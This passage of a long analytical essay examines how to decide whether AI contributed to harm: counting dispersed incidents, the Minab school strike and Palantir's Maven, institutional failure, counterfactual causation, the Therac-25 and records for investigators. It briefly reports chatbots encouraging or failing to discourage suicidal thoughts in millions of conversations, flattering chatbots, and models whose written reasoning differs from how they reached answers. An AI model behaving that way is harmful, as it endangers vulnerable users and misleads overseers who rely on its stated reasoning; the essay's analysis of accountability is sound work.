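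The defender can also group cases by their root cause. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to add together IT failures that have the same root cause, and its thresholds for a major incident include 100,000 affected clients. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI. Under such a rule, ten thousand wrong letters from one faulty model would count as a single incident with ten thousand victims.

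This is a good reply, but it narrows the claim. An insurer's algorithm, Tesla's driving software and a chatbot come from different companies and fail for different reasons, so flyingpenguin's list would split into several smaller counts. One of them might still be large enough to be a disaster, but anyone who says AI has caused a disaster would then have to name the system responsible.

### Subtracting the harm that AI prevents

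Another objection is that the argument counts all the harm to which AI contributes (gross harm) without subtracting the harm it prevents. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must use the net figure, and their own example shows how misleading a gross count can be. They estimated how often Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

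| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds while the chatbots became much safer per conversation. These figures are rough because they rest on OpenAI's percentages and on assumptions about other companies' users, and they count harmful responses rather than injuries. They are also gross figures, and estimating the net effect would require knowing what these people would have done without a chatbot, such as whether they would have called a helpline or talked to nobody.

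Defenders can answer that people normally measure a disaster by the harm it did, without subtracting the benefits of the technology involved. Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. That is a reason to keep automated aircraft, but nobody subtracts the passengers automation has saved from the 228 people who died when Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

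That answer justifies ignoring AI's benefits to other people, but not harm that the same people would have suffered without it. If the agency's clerks would have sent 9,000 of the 10,000 wrong letters themselves, the software added only 1,000. This correction is close to zero for an air crash, because almost everyone on board would otherwise have lived through the day, but it could remove nearly all of the total for dispersed harm. A defender of this view therefore has to subtract the harm that would have happened anyway, and flyingpenguin doesn't.

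### Whether the claim could be wrong

The hardest objection to answer is that a claim about hidden harm may be impossible to refute, because its supporters can treat any victims found as proof and say that companies hid the victims if none are found. flyingpenguin comes close to this when it says there has been no single spectacular disaster because powerful institutions work to prevent one, since the lack of evidence then counts as evidence of a cover-up.

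Kasirzadeh considers a milder version of the objection, that accumulating effects are too complex to track. She replies that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with early warning signs and critical thresholds, but she admits that such monitoring needs a lot of development. Her reply therefore does not yet answer the charge that the view is untestable.

Li and colleagues are more careful. They require researchers to specify an adverse outcome and a baseline, and they don't assume that heavy use is harmful. They cite mixed results. In one study, three weeks of repeated interaction with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social lives. In another, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot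 more fared worse, but this may be because unhappy people use it more. The null result is evidence against harm from the assigned kinds of use over four weeks, but it doesn't rule out harm over several years.

Someone who believes in a dispersed AI disaster should similarly commit in advance to a system, a kind of harm, a period and a minimum toll. They should then predict that records released through a court, a regulator or a leak will show far more victims than the press had reported. They should also predict that the harm became more common after the system was introduced, relative to similar places that did not use it, and less common after it was withdrawn. Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for this kind of abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks already do with fraud losses.

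The predicted toll has to be large enough to show up in the death totals. Suppose that 100 of the ten thousand people whose payments stopped would have died that winter anyway. Chance alone typically moves such a number up or down by about ten, so a hundred extra deaths would be unmistakable, but twelve would look like an ordinary bad winter. Twelve deaths exceed EM-DAT's threshold for a disaster, but investigators could not confirm or exclude them from the totals alone and would have to examine the deaths one by one.

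Someone who holds this view should give up the claim about a particular system if researchers with full access to its records study enough cases to detect the predicted harm and find that the people it affected fared no worse than similar people elsewhere. If this happens with several of the systems they had considered most harmful, they should give up the general claim too, rather than argue that the harm is in records that are still closed. They should also stop blaming the software at any agency that switches it off and keeps making the same mistakes at the same rate, because the software was not the reason households there lost money.

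## The view that institutions failed and AI is wrongly blamed

Some critics think an agency that switched off its software would keep making the same mistakes, because the main problem was that officials had let records go out of date or given staff too little time. They think talk about AI distracts from these failures. Kevin T. Baker argued this in *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on the American air strike that killed at least 175 people at a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The *Guardian* published a revised version.

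### A chatbot and an old database

Baker thinks journalists and Congress were looking at the wrong software after the strike. Within days, journalists were asking whether Claude had chosen the school as a target. Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the use of AI, and the *New Yorker* asked whether Claude could be trusted to obey orders in combat. But the military ran its targeting on Palantir's Maven Smart System, and the school was in that system because a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed it as a military facility. Maven gained language models only in late 2024, to summarise documents and answer queries. Older software finds and tracks the targets by recognising objects in images and combining data from different sensors. Baker pieced this together from product demonstrations, conference talks and training material, so it is an outsider's account of a partly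 secret system.

He also blames the speed of the process. About two thousand people worked on targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In later army exercises, twenty soldiers using Maven handled the same volume, and by 2024 the stated goal was a thousand targeting decisions an hour. That would give each soldier 72 seconds per decision. A web search would have shown that the building was a school, but Baker argues that nobody working at that pace would have done one.

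Baker makes a stronger case against the database than against speed. The thousand decisions an hour were a goal, not a rate measured in Iran. His figure of six thousand targets struck in three weeks comes to about twelve an hour. Officers consider more targets than they strike, and the first day was probably busier than average, but twelve an hour would leave a small team time for a web search. He also quotes a former defence official who said the building had been on a target list for years. If so, the military had years to check the entry, and a slower process on the day might have missed the mistake too.

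### Charismatic technology

Baker explains why people argued about Claude and not about Maven using an idea from Morgan Ames's 2019 book *The Charisma Machine*. A charismatic technology draws attention, resources and credit or blame away from the rest of the system around it. Only a technology's supporters spread hype, and its critics claim to see through it. Charisma affects critics too, because someone who says that Claude killed the children considers Claude just as important as its sellers do.

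Maven once attracted this kind of attention too. In 2018 more than four thousand Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on it, and Google gave up the contract. By 2026 Maven had become ordinary military infrastructure, and hardly anyone outside the military was arguing about it.

Ames's idea can explain where attention went, but not what caused the strike, because a technology can get too much attention and still have contributed to a harm. It is also hard to test, since praise and criticism both count as signs of charisma. Counting news stories about Claude and about Maven would help test it, but Baker gives examples instead.

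Letters to the *Guardian* argued that "AI error" removes the human subject from the sentence, as in "an AI error destroyed the school" instead of "an officer approved the strike". A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026), likewise complains that the debate about AI obscures the guilt of the Americans responsible. Baker's examples of human decisions include starting the war and treating deliberation as a delay. He writes that calling the strike an AI problem gives the people who made those decisions "a place to hide".

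But if officials can avoid blame by pointing to a chatbot, they can also avoid it by pointing to a department. The phrase "institutional failure" doesn't name anyone responsible, and "the database was out of date" leaves out whoever should have updated it.

### Judgment that an organisation cannot admit to

Baker's explanation of such failures applies to a benefits office as well as to an air force. An organisation that runs on formal procedure still needs people who interpret the rules and notice when a case doesn't fit them. But its authority comes from appearing to follow rules, and if it admitted that outcomes depend on its staff's discretion, the procedure would look optional. He calls this the "bureaucratic double bind". Staff therefore exercise judgment while appearing only to follow the procedure, and because nobody acknowledges this work, a reformer can mistake it for waste.

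Suppose the benefits office's manual tells caseworkers to stop a payment when the tax record shows undeclared income. An experienced caseworker phones the claimant first, though the manual doesn't mention it, because she knows that tax records run months behind. A consultant who times her work finds ten unexplained minutes per file and recommends software that would eliminate them. With the software, the office follows its manual exactly, and it starts sending stop-payment letters to people who have lost their jobs but whose tax records still show wages.

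In Baker's view, Palantir did this to military targeting. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has written with contempt about weekly reports and about meetings held to prepare for other meetings. Baker replies that those meetings gave people a chance to notice mistakes. He cites Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the 2003 air operations over Iraq, in which British officers led some shifts. The British officers worked more slowly than the Americans and reconsidered risks before approving a strike. Their shifts had no friendly fire and no significant collateral damage.

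This is suggestive, but the British officers also worked under tighter rules of engagement, and Baker does not report how many strikes each side handled. The rules, the pace or a smaller number of strikes could each explain the better record.

### Igloo White and the Belgrade embassy

Baker uses older cases to argue that the pattern predates modern AI. In Operation Igloo White, which began in the late 1960s, the American military scattered twenty thousand acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle route North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. Computers in Thailand analysed the signals and predicted where convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those positions. The programme cost a billion dollars a year. But the sensors could not tell a truck from an ox cart. The North Vietnamese played recordings of engines, herded animals past the sensors and hung buckets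 of urine in the trees to set off the chemical detectors.

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign. The CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. When reconnaissance flights could not find the wrecks, airmen joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater".

In the other case, from 1999, the records were wrong before any computer processed them. During NATO's air war over Kosovo, General Wesley Clark demanded two thousand targets, and the CIA proposed its only target of the war, a Yugoslav procurement office in Belgrade. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the position from three outdated maps. The bombs hit the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the intended building, and killed three Chinese journalists. The State Department knew the embassy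 had moved there, but the military's database of buildings did not include the move.

Several reviews failed to catch the error. Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer and Baker's source for this account, attributes this to "circular reporting", in which each review relied on the one before, so a single mistake looked as if several people had confirmed it. On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts but could not name a specific concern when asked about collateral damage.

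The Belgrade embassy bombing is the better precedent for the view that AI is wrongly blamed. It involved the same kind of mistake as Minab, an outdated record of what stood on a site, but no machine learning. It gives less support to Baker's argument about speed, because reviewers looked at the target more than once and still missed the error. A single case also cannot show how often such mistakes happen with and without software like Maven, so Belgrade would be consistent even with Maven making them twice as common.

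Igloo White, by contrast, is evidence that automation can make an institution's faults worse, which doesn't show that people blame automation wrongly. The automated system was itself a source of the error, because nobody could see what the sensors were detecting. The Air Force wanted good news, which the system's reports provided, and it had no other measure of success.

### Many hands

Blaming the institution leaves open who in it was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains why the two obvious solutions fail. Punishing individuals can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm. Holding only the organisation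 responsible treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent.

He would hold people responsible for an outcome if their action or failure to act was one of its causes and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. Executives therefore cannot plead ignorance of a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff were under pressure to finish quickly, even if they did not foresee that particular one.

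Thompson also considers the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If any of ten clerks would have approved the same wrong letter, this excuse would clear whichever one did, and nobody would be responsible for the approval. He therefore also counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient action.

The claim that an agency would have failed people even without its software has the same form as the clerk's excuse. If this reasoning excuses the software, it also excuses the clerks whenever the software would have sent the letters without them. But Thompson's rule is for deciding who must answer for a harm, not for measuring how much harm the software added.

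Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper she co-wrote, return to the four for machine learning:

- many hands: so many people work on a system that nobody can trace who caused the harm;
- bugs: developers treat errors as unavoidable, so a careless mistake no longer looks like anyone's fault;
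- the computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine as if it were a moral agent;
- ownership without liability: software companies own their products but disclaim responsibility for them, often in terms of service that users accept with a click.

The complaint about "AI error" is that it makes the computer a scapegoat, but only one of the four barriers consists of blaming the computer too much. Developers who dismiss a bug, or disclaim responsibility for it in the small print, are avoiding blame that their product may deserve. Institutions can also trust a computer too much. In the Horizon scandal, the British Post Office prosecuted branch managers over losses that faulty accounting software had reported.

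### Whether AI and the institution can be separated

Baker objects to blaming language models for the Minab strike, but he believes technology played a large part in it. In his account, the old database entry became lethal because a fast, automated process carried it through to a strike without anyone stopping to check. He attributes the failure to Palantir and says Maven is what the Google employees feared in 2018.

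How far Minab counts as an AI case depends on which part of Maven mattered. Its image-recognition software is machine learning and clearly meets the OECD's definition of AI. But Baker puts more weight on the way Maven merged eight or nine separate systems into one screen, where targets move through columns from proposal to approval. Much of that could be rule-based automation. If the school came from an old list rather than from an image the software had analysed, Maven's automation may have contributed a lot to the strike without its machine learning playing any part.

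The political scientist Henry Farrell rejects the choice between blaming AI and blaming the institution. In *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*, he points out that modern armies depend more on complex organisation than on muscle or equipment, and that the Pentagon values AI because it could improve coordination. For example, a language model can help remove secret sources from a classified document before officers share it with allies. Farrell worries less about autonomous robots than about "pseudo-autonomous systems embedded in bureaucracies", which let officials do things they could not do before, but with many errors. He compares the danger to Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil*, in which an insect caught in a teleprinter causes the authorities to pursue the wrong man.

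Farrell was writing about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the military use of Claude and does not discuss Minab, but his argument applies there too. If software is part of how an office works, as its forms and filing cabinets are, then a failure of the software is a failure of the office. Showing that the institution failed therefore does not rule out AI as a cause.

It still makes sense to ask what AI contributed, by comparing what the office did with what it would have done using its previous forms and filing cabinets. Farrell's own claim that AI gives bureaucracies new abilities is about that difference, and it could be true of some offices but not others.

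### Whether AI makes institutions fail

Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, go further and argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI can cause an institution to fail. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. They define an institution as the shared norms of a field such as medicine or law, which organisations such as hospitals and courts put into practice, and argue that AI damages these norms in three ways.

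People who hand their work to AI lose the skill to do it themselves, and employees who never learned the work cannot teach it to their successors. AI also "short-circuits" decisions by removing the moments when people reflect, disagree and change a rule that isn't working. When an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that care now costs more, not whether there was a good reason. Finally, AI reduces contact between people, which weakens the trust that lets colleagues argue and still cooperate.

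The second of these claims is close to Baker's. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a system error. Like the caseworker's phone call, his decision was not part of the procedure. But Baker blames particular people for designing judgment out of the targeting process, whereas Hartzog and Silbey think that AI tends to remove judgment wherever organisations use it as designed. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, also notes that Hartzog and Silbey's argument does not depend on misuse.

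If they are right, software may have caused an agency's mistakes even if the agency keeps making them after switching it off. Suppose a risk score did the experienced caseworkers' job for five years, and they left during that time. Their successors never learned to phone claimants, so the mistakes would continue without the software. Only a baseline from before the software was introduced would reveal this, and many offices have none.

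The evidence for such a strong claim is thin. Hartzog and Silbey reason mostly from how AI systems work and from separate examples, and they do not measure any institution before and after it adopted AI. One study they cite found that 42 per cent of people who received careless AI-made work from a colleague saw that colleague as less trustworthy. This loss of trust harms an office, but it is much less serious than the destruction of an institution.

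In footnotes, they also concede that removing AI would not necessarily repair institutions, which they describe as already fragile and ineffective. Their other concession, which they credit to the legal scholar Ari Waldman, is that AI may move human judgment more than it replaces it, from a doctor with a patient to a programmer designing a system. In that case, someone could in principle hold the programmer accountable for the judgment.

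Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the paper he is responding to seems to compare AI with institutions as they ought to be. His objection appears in the abstract of his response, which is reproduced in the blog post *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* A real court may be slow and too expensive for most people. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to flawed help from AI is no help at all. Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for the legal journal Jotwell, mentions that Perlman drafted his response with Claude and runs a school that promotes AI, but what AI should be compared with is still a good question.

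Horwitz agrees with much of the warning but doubts the order of events. He sees respect for hierarchy and settled roles being lost well before generative AI. In 2020, for example, *New York Times* reporters revolted against an editor in a separate part of the paper, and the publisher gave in. He suggests that AI may be an accelerant poured over a house that is already on fire. Accident investigators would call that a contributing cause, a factor that makes a harm more likely or larger but is not sufficient to produce it. This view is more plausible than the claim that AI is a death sentence, and it implies that an institution's earlier faults do not clear the software of blame.

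In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper but wants the word "generative" in its title, because he thinks the argument applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI. Hartzog and Silbey define AI more broadly, to include predictive software such as facial recognition and automated decision systems. Their argument would therefore also cover a benefits agency's older risk scores.

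### What each diagnosis changes

Blaming an AI error suggests repairing or replacing the model. That works when the model was at fault, for example because it counted irregular pay as a sign of fraud in its risk scores, but it would not have corrected an old database entry. According to Baker, the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic, and replacing one language model with another is often a simple change of settings. The same list of targets could then pass through the same process with a different chatbot.

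Those who blame the office would update its records and give its staff time to raise doubts. In the Belgrade case, another review of the same documents would probably have repeated the error, so somebody needed to ask the State Department, which had its own information. Thompson proposes naming people in advance to watch over an organisation's structure and correct its weaknesses, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. For a targeting database, that could mean an official whose job is to recheck old entries. He wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that the two aims conflict, because the people who know an organisation best usually work there and have friends in it.

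The letters about "AI error" point towards holding people liable, which is often the remedy institutions most want to avoid. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately named no culprits. One of its chairmen later said that a list of them would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this omission made the report a worse guide for later officials. But liability can also fall on whoever is in the moral crumple zone, such as an officer with 72 seconds for each target. By Thompson's standard, a manager who set that pace and should have known it would cause mistakes has a weaker excuse than the officer.

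Hartzog and Silbey want to ban some uses of AI outright, including facial-recognition surveillance. If AI does its damage while working as designed, as they argue, a more accurate model would not help. But a ban would be a poor remedy for an office whose clerks made the same mistakes before it bought any software.

The people closest to a failure have an interest in how it is explained. An agency can shift the blame to its supplier by reporting an AI error, and the supplier can shift it back by reporting bad data. Both accounts may be partly true, but an investigator who accepts either without checking it lets one of the parties decide who is held responsible.

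## How to tell whether AI made a difference to a failure

An investigator checking both the agency's account and the supplier's has to know how the software could have contributed to the failure, which it can do without giving a wrong answer. An AI system can play four causal roles in a failure, and the investigator has to ask a different question to detect each one.

### Four causal roles

| Role | Example from the benefits office | Question that detects it |
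|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | A claimant's file is accurate, but the model gives her a high fraud score because her pay is irregular | Does the system still get this case wrong when it has correct data? |
| Missed error | The tax record is out of date, and the software acts on it although managers expected it to catch such mistakes | Who relied on the system to catch this kind of error, and why? |
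| Multiplied error | Clerks have always misread one kind of income, and the software repeats the misreading across the whole country | How many people did the error reach each month before the system arrived, and how many afterwards? |
| Removed check | A caseworker used to phone claimants before stopping a payment, and the agency cut her job when it bought the software | Who would have stopped this before, and what are they doing now? |

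People usually use "AI error" to mean a wrong output. The supplier can often disprove that one occurred by running the file again with correct data, but the software may still have missed an error, multiplied it or replaced the person who would have noticed it. In Baker's account of the Minab strike, for example, an old database entry makes a wrong output unlikely, but the software could still have contributed in any of the other three ways.

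A missed error counts against the software only if somebody had reason to expect the software to check for it. A calculator is not at fault for correctly adding the wrong figures. But if the supplier advertised the software as a way to find outdated records, or if managers stopped checking records because they had it, the office was operating on the expectation that the software would check them.

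### The counterfactual test

Courts face a similar problem when several people contributed to an injury. They usually ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm without the defendant's act, a counterfactual test that lawyers call the "but-for" test. Here, the question is whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains why British and American courts often modify or abandon the test, and the same difficulties arise with software.

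It can be hard to prove that a missing safeguard would have prevented a particular harm. Suppose someone has destroyed the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman falls overboard and drowns. To find that he would otherwise have lived, a court must believe that somebody would have thought of the life preserver, thrown it in time and landed it within his reach. When a check has been removed, we similarly have to guess whether the caseworker would have phoned, the claimant would have answered, and the caseworker would have believed her. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the calls would have prevented about half of the wrong letters (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The missing calls would then account for about 5,000 of 10,000 wrong letters, even though nobody could tell a particular household whether a call would have saved its payment. Some courts deal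 with this uncertainty by asking only whether the act changed the victim's chances.

The test is also unhelpful when several failures were each necessary. Say a tax record was out of date, the software stopped a claimant's payment because of it, and nobody phoned. She would have kept her money if any one of these had gone differently, so the test counts all three as causes and cannot rank them. It therefore supports both people who blame the AI and people who blame the agency. Courts commonly hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole harm in such cases, but that does not show how much each failure mattered.

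If two failures were each enough to cause the harm, the test counts neither as a cause. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Neither fire was necessary, but no court accepts that neither was a cause. Some legal theorists therefore count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Each fire meets this definition because, together with the dry timber, it would have been enough without the other. Thompson's answer to the clerk's excuse works in much the same way.

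The weaker test of contribution requires only that the system made the harm more likely, larger or earlier. Timing can matter a good deal, because a household that loses its benefit in March instead of June goes without that income for three more months, even if a clerk would have made the same mistake in June.

But almost anything counts as a contributing cause if the test is weak enough. The encyclopedia's example is that Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. Electricity was likewise necessary for the benefits office to send its letters. Saying that AI contributed to a harm therefore means little without an estimate of how much harm it added.

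### Two thousand wrong flags

Whether an AI system seems to have increased or reduced harm can depend on what we assume would have happened without it. Suppose an office's clerks check 10,000 files a year and wrongly flag 1% of them as fraudulent, which is 100 people. The office then buys a system that checks 400,000 files and wrongly flags 0.5%, which is 2,000 people. The system wrongly flags twenty times as many people as the clerks did, but half as many as they would have if they had checked all 400,000 files at their usual error rate. The office has no human review of the system's flags, and one that caught 80% of the errors would have left 400 people wrongly flagged.

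| Comparison | Wrong flags in that case | Difference from the actual 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks check 10,000 files, as before | 100 | 1,900 fewer |
| Clerks check all 400,000 files | 4,000 | 2,000 more |
| The system checks only 10,000 files | 50 | 1,950 fewer |
| The system checks 400,000 files and people review its flags | 400 | 1,600 fewer |
| A perfect model checks 400,000 files | 0 | 2,000 fewer |

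A perfect model would have prevented all of the harm, a return to the old volume would have prevented 97.5% of it, and a review 80%. These figures add up to 277.5% because each is the share of the harm that changing one thing alone would have prevented.

Counting the changes one at a time does not give fixed shares either, because the shares depend on which change comes first. Wrong flags rise from 100 to 2,000 in both orders. If the office replaces the clerks with the model and then expands, the model removes 50 wrong flags and the expansion adds 1,950. If it expands first, the expansion adds 3,900 and the model removes 2,000.

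Causes that interact have no fixed shares in a result. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1974 article on genes and environment, illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure what each contributed by counting bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks while the other only prepares mortar for him, comparing the volume of brick with the volume of mortar would not show who contributed more. The error rate and the number of files interact in the same way, because the harm is one multiplied by the other.

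Some comparisons are still better than others. The supplier will prefer the one with 4,000 wrong flags, in which its product halves the harm. But checking 400,000 files by hand would have taken forty times as many clerks, and unless the agency had meant to hire them, those 4,000 wrong flags would never have happened. An investigator who wants to know whether adopting the system made a difference should compare it with what the agency would otherwise have done, which was probably to go on checking 10,000 files. The attributable fraction, meaning the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure, is then 1,900 out of 2,000, or 95%.

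The review is more useful for deciding what to fix. Suppose the system flags 20,000 files in all, correctly or not, and a proper review takes ten minutes per file. Reviewing them all would take about 3,300 hours a year, or roughly two full-time clerks. Managers who saved those two salaries and left 1,600 more people wrongly flagged bear serious responsibility, but this does not reduce the 95%, because without the system there would have been no flags to review.

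### An operator who pressed "P"

Suppose the office did have a clerk approve every flag. The software may still have helped cause the harm, though the agency might deny this on the grounds that a person made each decision. The classic example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s. Leveson (2017), in the retrospective *The Therac-25*, counts six patients who received massive overdoses from the machine between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the overdoses were fatal. The machine's software was rule-based automation, not AI, but its operators were in much the same position as a clerk who approves flags.

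*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses official documents and testimony to reconstruct the best-documented of these accidents, which happened on 21 March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, quickly corrected it, and started the beam when the screen read "beam ready". The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The screen also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed. But the machine had already given him an overdose. He was getting up to find help when she pressed the key, but she could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500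 to 25,000, and he died five months after the accident.

She approved the treatment, but her approval was a very weak check. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes messages that often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had stopped reacting to the messages, and that her instructors had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. The screen at Tyler was also wrong, and even an attentive operator who believed it would have thought the patient needed more radiation.

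Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and the machine stopped with the same message. This time the intercom worked, so she heard him moaning and ran into the room. He died within three weeks. Pressing "P" to dismiss the message may have made the March accident worse, but a patient could receive a fatal dose before any message appeared.

An older machine, the Therac-20, provides an unusually good counterfactual because it contained the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited the settings in odd ways blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, but nobody received an overdose because separate hardware circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for that protection, so the programming error and the missing hardware check were both necessary for the deaths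 at Tyler. A benefits agency could make a similar comparison if two of its regional offices used the same model but only one still phoned claimants.

The manufacturer made the cause harder to find. After the March accident, its engineers tested the machine for a day, failed to reproduce the malfunction and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital's physicist and the operator later reproduced the malfunction by practising until they could edit the settings fast enough. A few months before the March accident, a patient in Yakima, Washington, had developed striped burns. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see if its wires matched the stripes, and the manufacturer sent the hospital two pages of reasons why its machine could not be responsible.

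Leveson and Turner think it is misleading to blame the accidents only on a software error, because fixing the errors one by one did not make the machine safe. Leveson adds that a manufacturer can't leave checking to operators without giving them some way to detect errors. In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, calls a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions a design failure, and says that illusory oversight of military AI is worse than none. This is too strong as a general rule, since a review that catches 80% of wrong flags is worth having. But such a review needs time, information that does not come from the system, and reviewers who are free to refuse approval.

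### The six mechanisms of AI harm

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts AI harms into six mechanisms. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, when developers build a system to do harm;
- misuse, when users do harm with a system against its developers' intentions;
- attacks on AI systems.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, such as errors, malfunctions and bias;
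- failures of human oversight;
- integration harm, when a system works as intended but does damage because of where and how an organisation uses it.

The four causal roles can each fall under more than one mechanism in this list, because the mechanisms depend partly on what people intended. A hacker who tampers with a risk model and a developer who trains it badly can produce the same wrong output. The two schemes are easier to match for accidental harm. A wrong output is an AI failure, and a missed error often also involves a failure of oversight. Multiplied errors and removed checks are mostly integration harm, since the software may be working correctly.

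Hoffmann found AI failures in 89 of 200 randomly chosen incidents, more than any other mechanism. She suspects integration harm is underrepresented because it makes less striking news. If so, incident databases will tend to miss the two roles that are also hardest to identify from a single case.

Her example of failed oversight is an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom took. The testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat the test for others, and over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid. They declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and classed the rest as questionable. The government cancelled thousands of visas. The reviewers cleared none of the flagged tests, although how often they stopped short of "invalid" could have looked like independent judgment.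 Nobody acted on the most obvious warning, the 97% flag rate.

Hoffmann's example of integration harm is ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. A 2024 evaluation found that it led to about 70 police dispatches a day in Chicago, twice as many as before. Officers then reached emergency callers later and were less likely to make an arrest. This is close to a removed check, even though nobody lost a job, because the system took up the time of people whom others depended on. Hoffmann requires a "direct link" between system and harm, but she must mean this loosely, since the link from a microphone to a caller across town runs through a dispatcher and a busy officer. By that standard, a phone call that a caseworker no longer has time to make should count too.

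### Records and signs

Press reports seldom contain what the counterfactual test needs. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, had a language model read news about workplace incidents and judge, for instance, whether each would still have happened if the AI had been "practical" instead of "imaginative". They concluded that a mismatch between the AI's traits and what workers wanted had caused 83% of the incidents. The question is a sensible one, but a model that has only news stories to go on can judge what sounds plausible, not what an office would have done. An investigator should ask for these records instead:

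| Record | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of inputs, outputs and times | Whether the data were right, and whether staff saw the output before they decided | A log may name a person as in control when the system had left no time to act |
| Version history | Whether errors began after a change to the model, its data, its instructions or the software around it | Several harmless-looking changes can do damage together |
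| Error rates before and after adoption | Changes in both the rate and the number of people affected | The office may have changed what it counts as an error |
| Time per review | Whether reviewers could have read the file | An average can hide rushed days |
| Override rates | How often staff rejected the output, and what happened to them if they did | Staff may soften a decision without ever reversing it |
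| Staffing changes | Who left or changed jobs, and which checks ended with them | Informal checks may appear in no job description |

The warning about control comes from American investigations of partly automated cars, which Hoffmann cites. In many crashes the software handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. An investigator who relied on a log of who was driving at the moment of the crash would blame the driver.

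For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have the exact version of the system, its written reasoning, and details of every tool it used, so that they can re-run the incident. The written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, so investigators should treat it with some caution. They also need to act quickly, because suppliers may not keep records for long. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. If a claimant appeals after three months, the supplier's log may no longer exist, and investigators would have to rely on any log the agency kept.

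With these records, several signs point towards an AI role:

- The version in use at the time gives the same wrong output again when investigators enter the same correct data.
- Errors rose soon after the system arrived or changed, and did not rise at similar offices without it.
- The office makes many more decisions than before with the same staff or fewer.
- Reviewers approve nearly everything, in less time than it takes to read a file.
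- A check that used to catch this kind of mistake ended when the system came in.
- Staff who override the system must justify themselves, while those who accept its output need not.

Other signs count against one:

- Staff made the decision before the output existed, or never opened it.
- The office made the same mistake at the same rate before it had the system, and the number of people affected has not grown.
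- Similar offices without the system make the mistake just as often.
- The data were already wrong, nobody expected the system to check them, and the old procedure would have let them through.
- Reviewers had enough time and their own sources of information, and they recorded a reason for the decision that did not depend on the output.
- The mistakes continue at the same rate after the office switches the system off and restores the staff and checks it had before.

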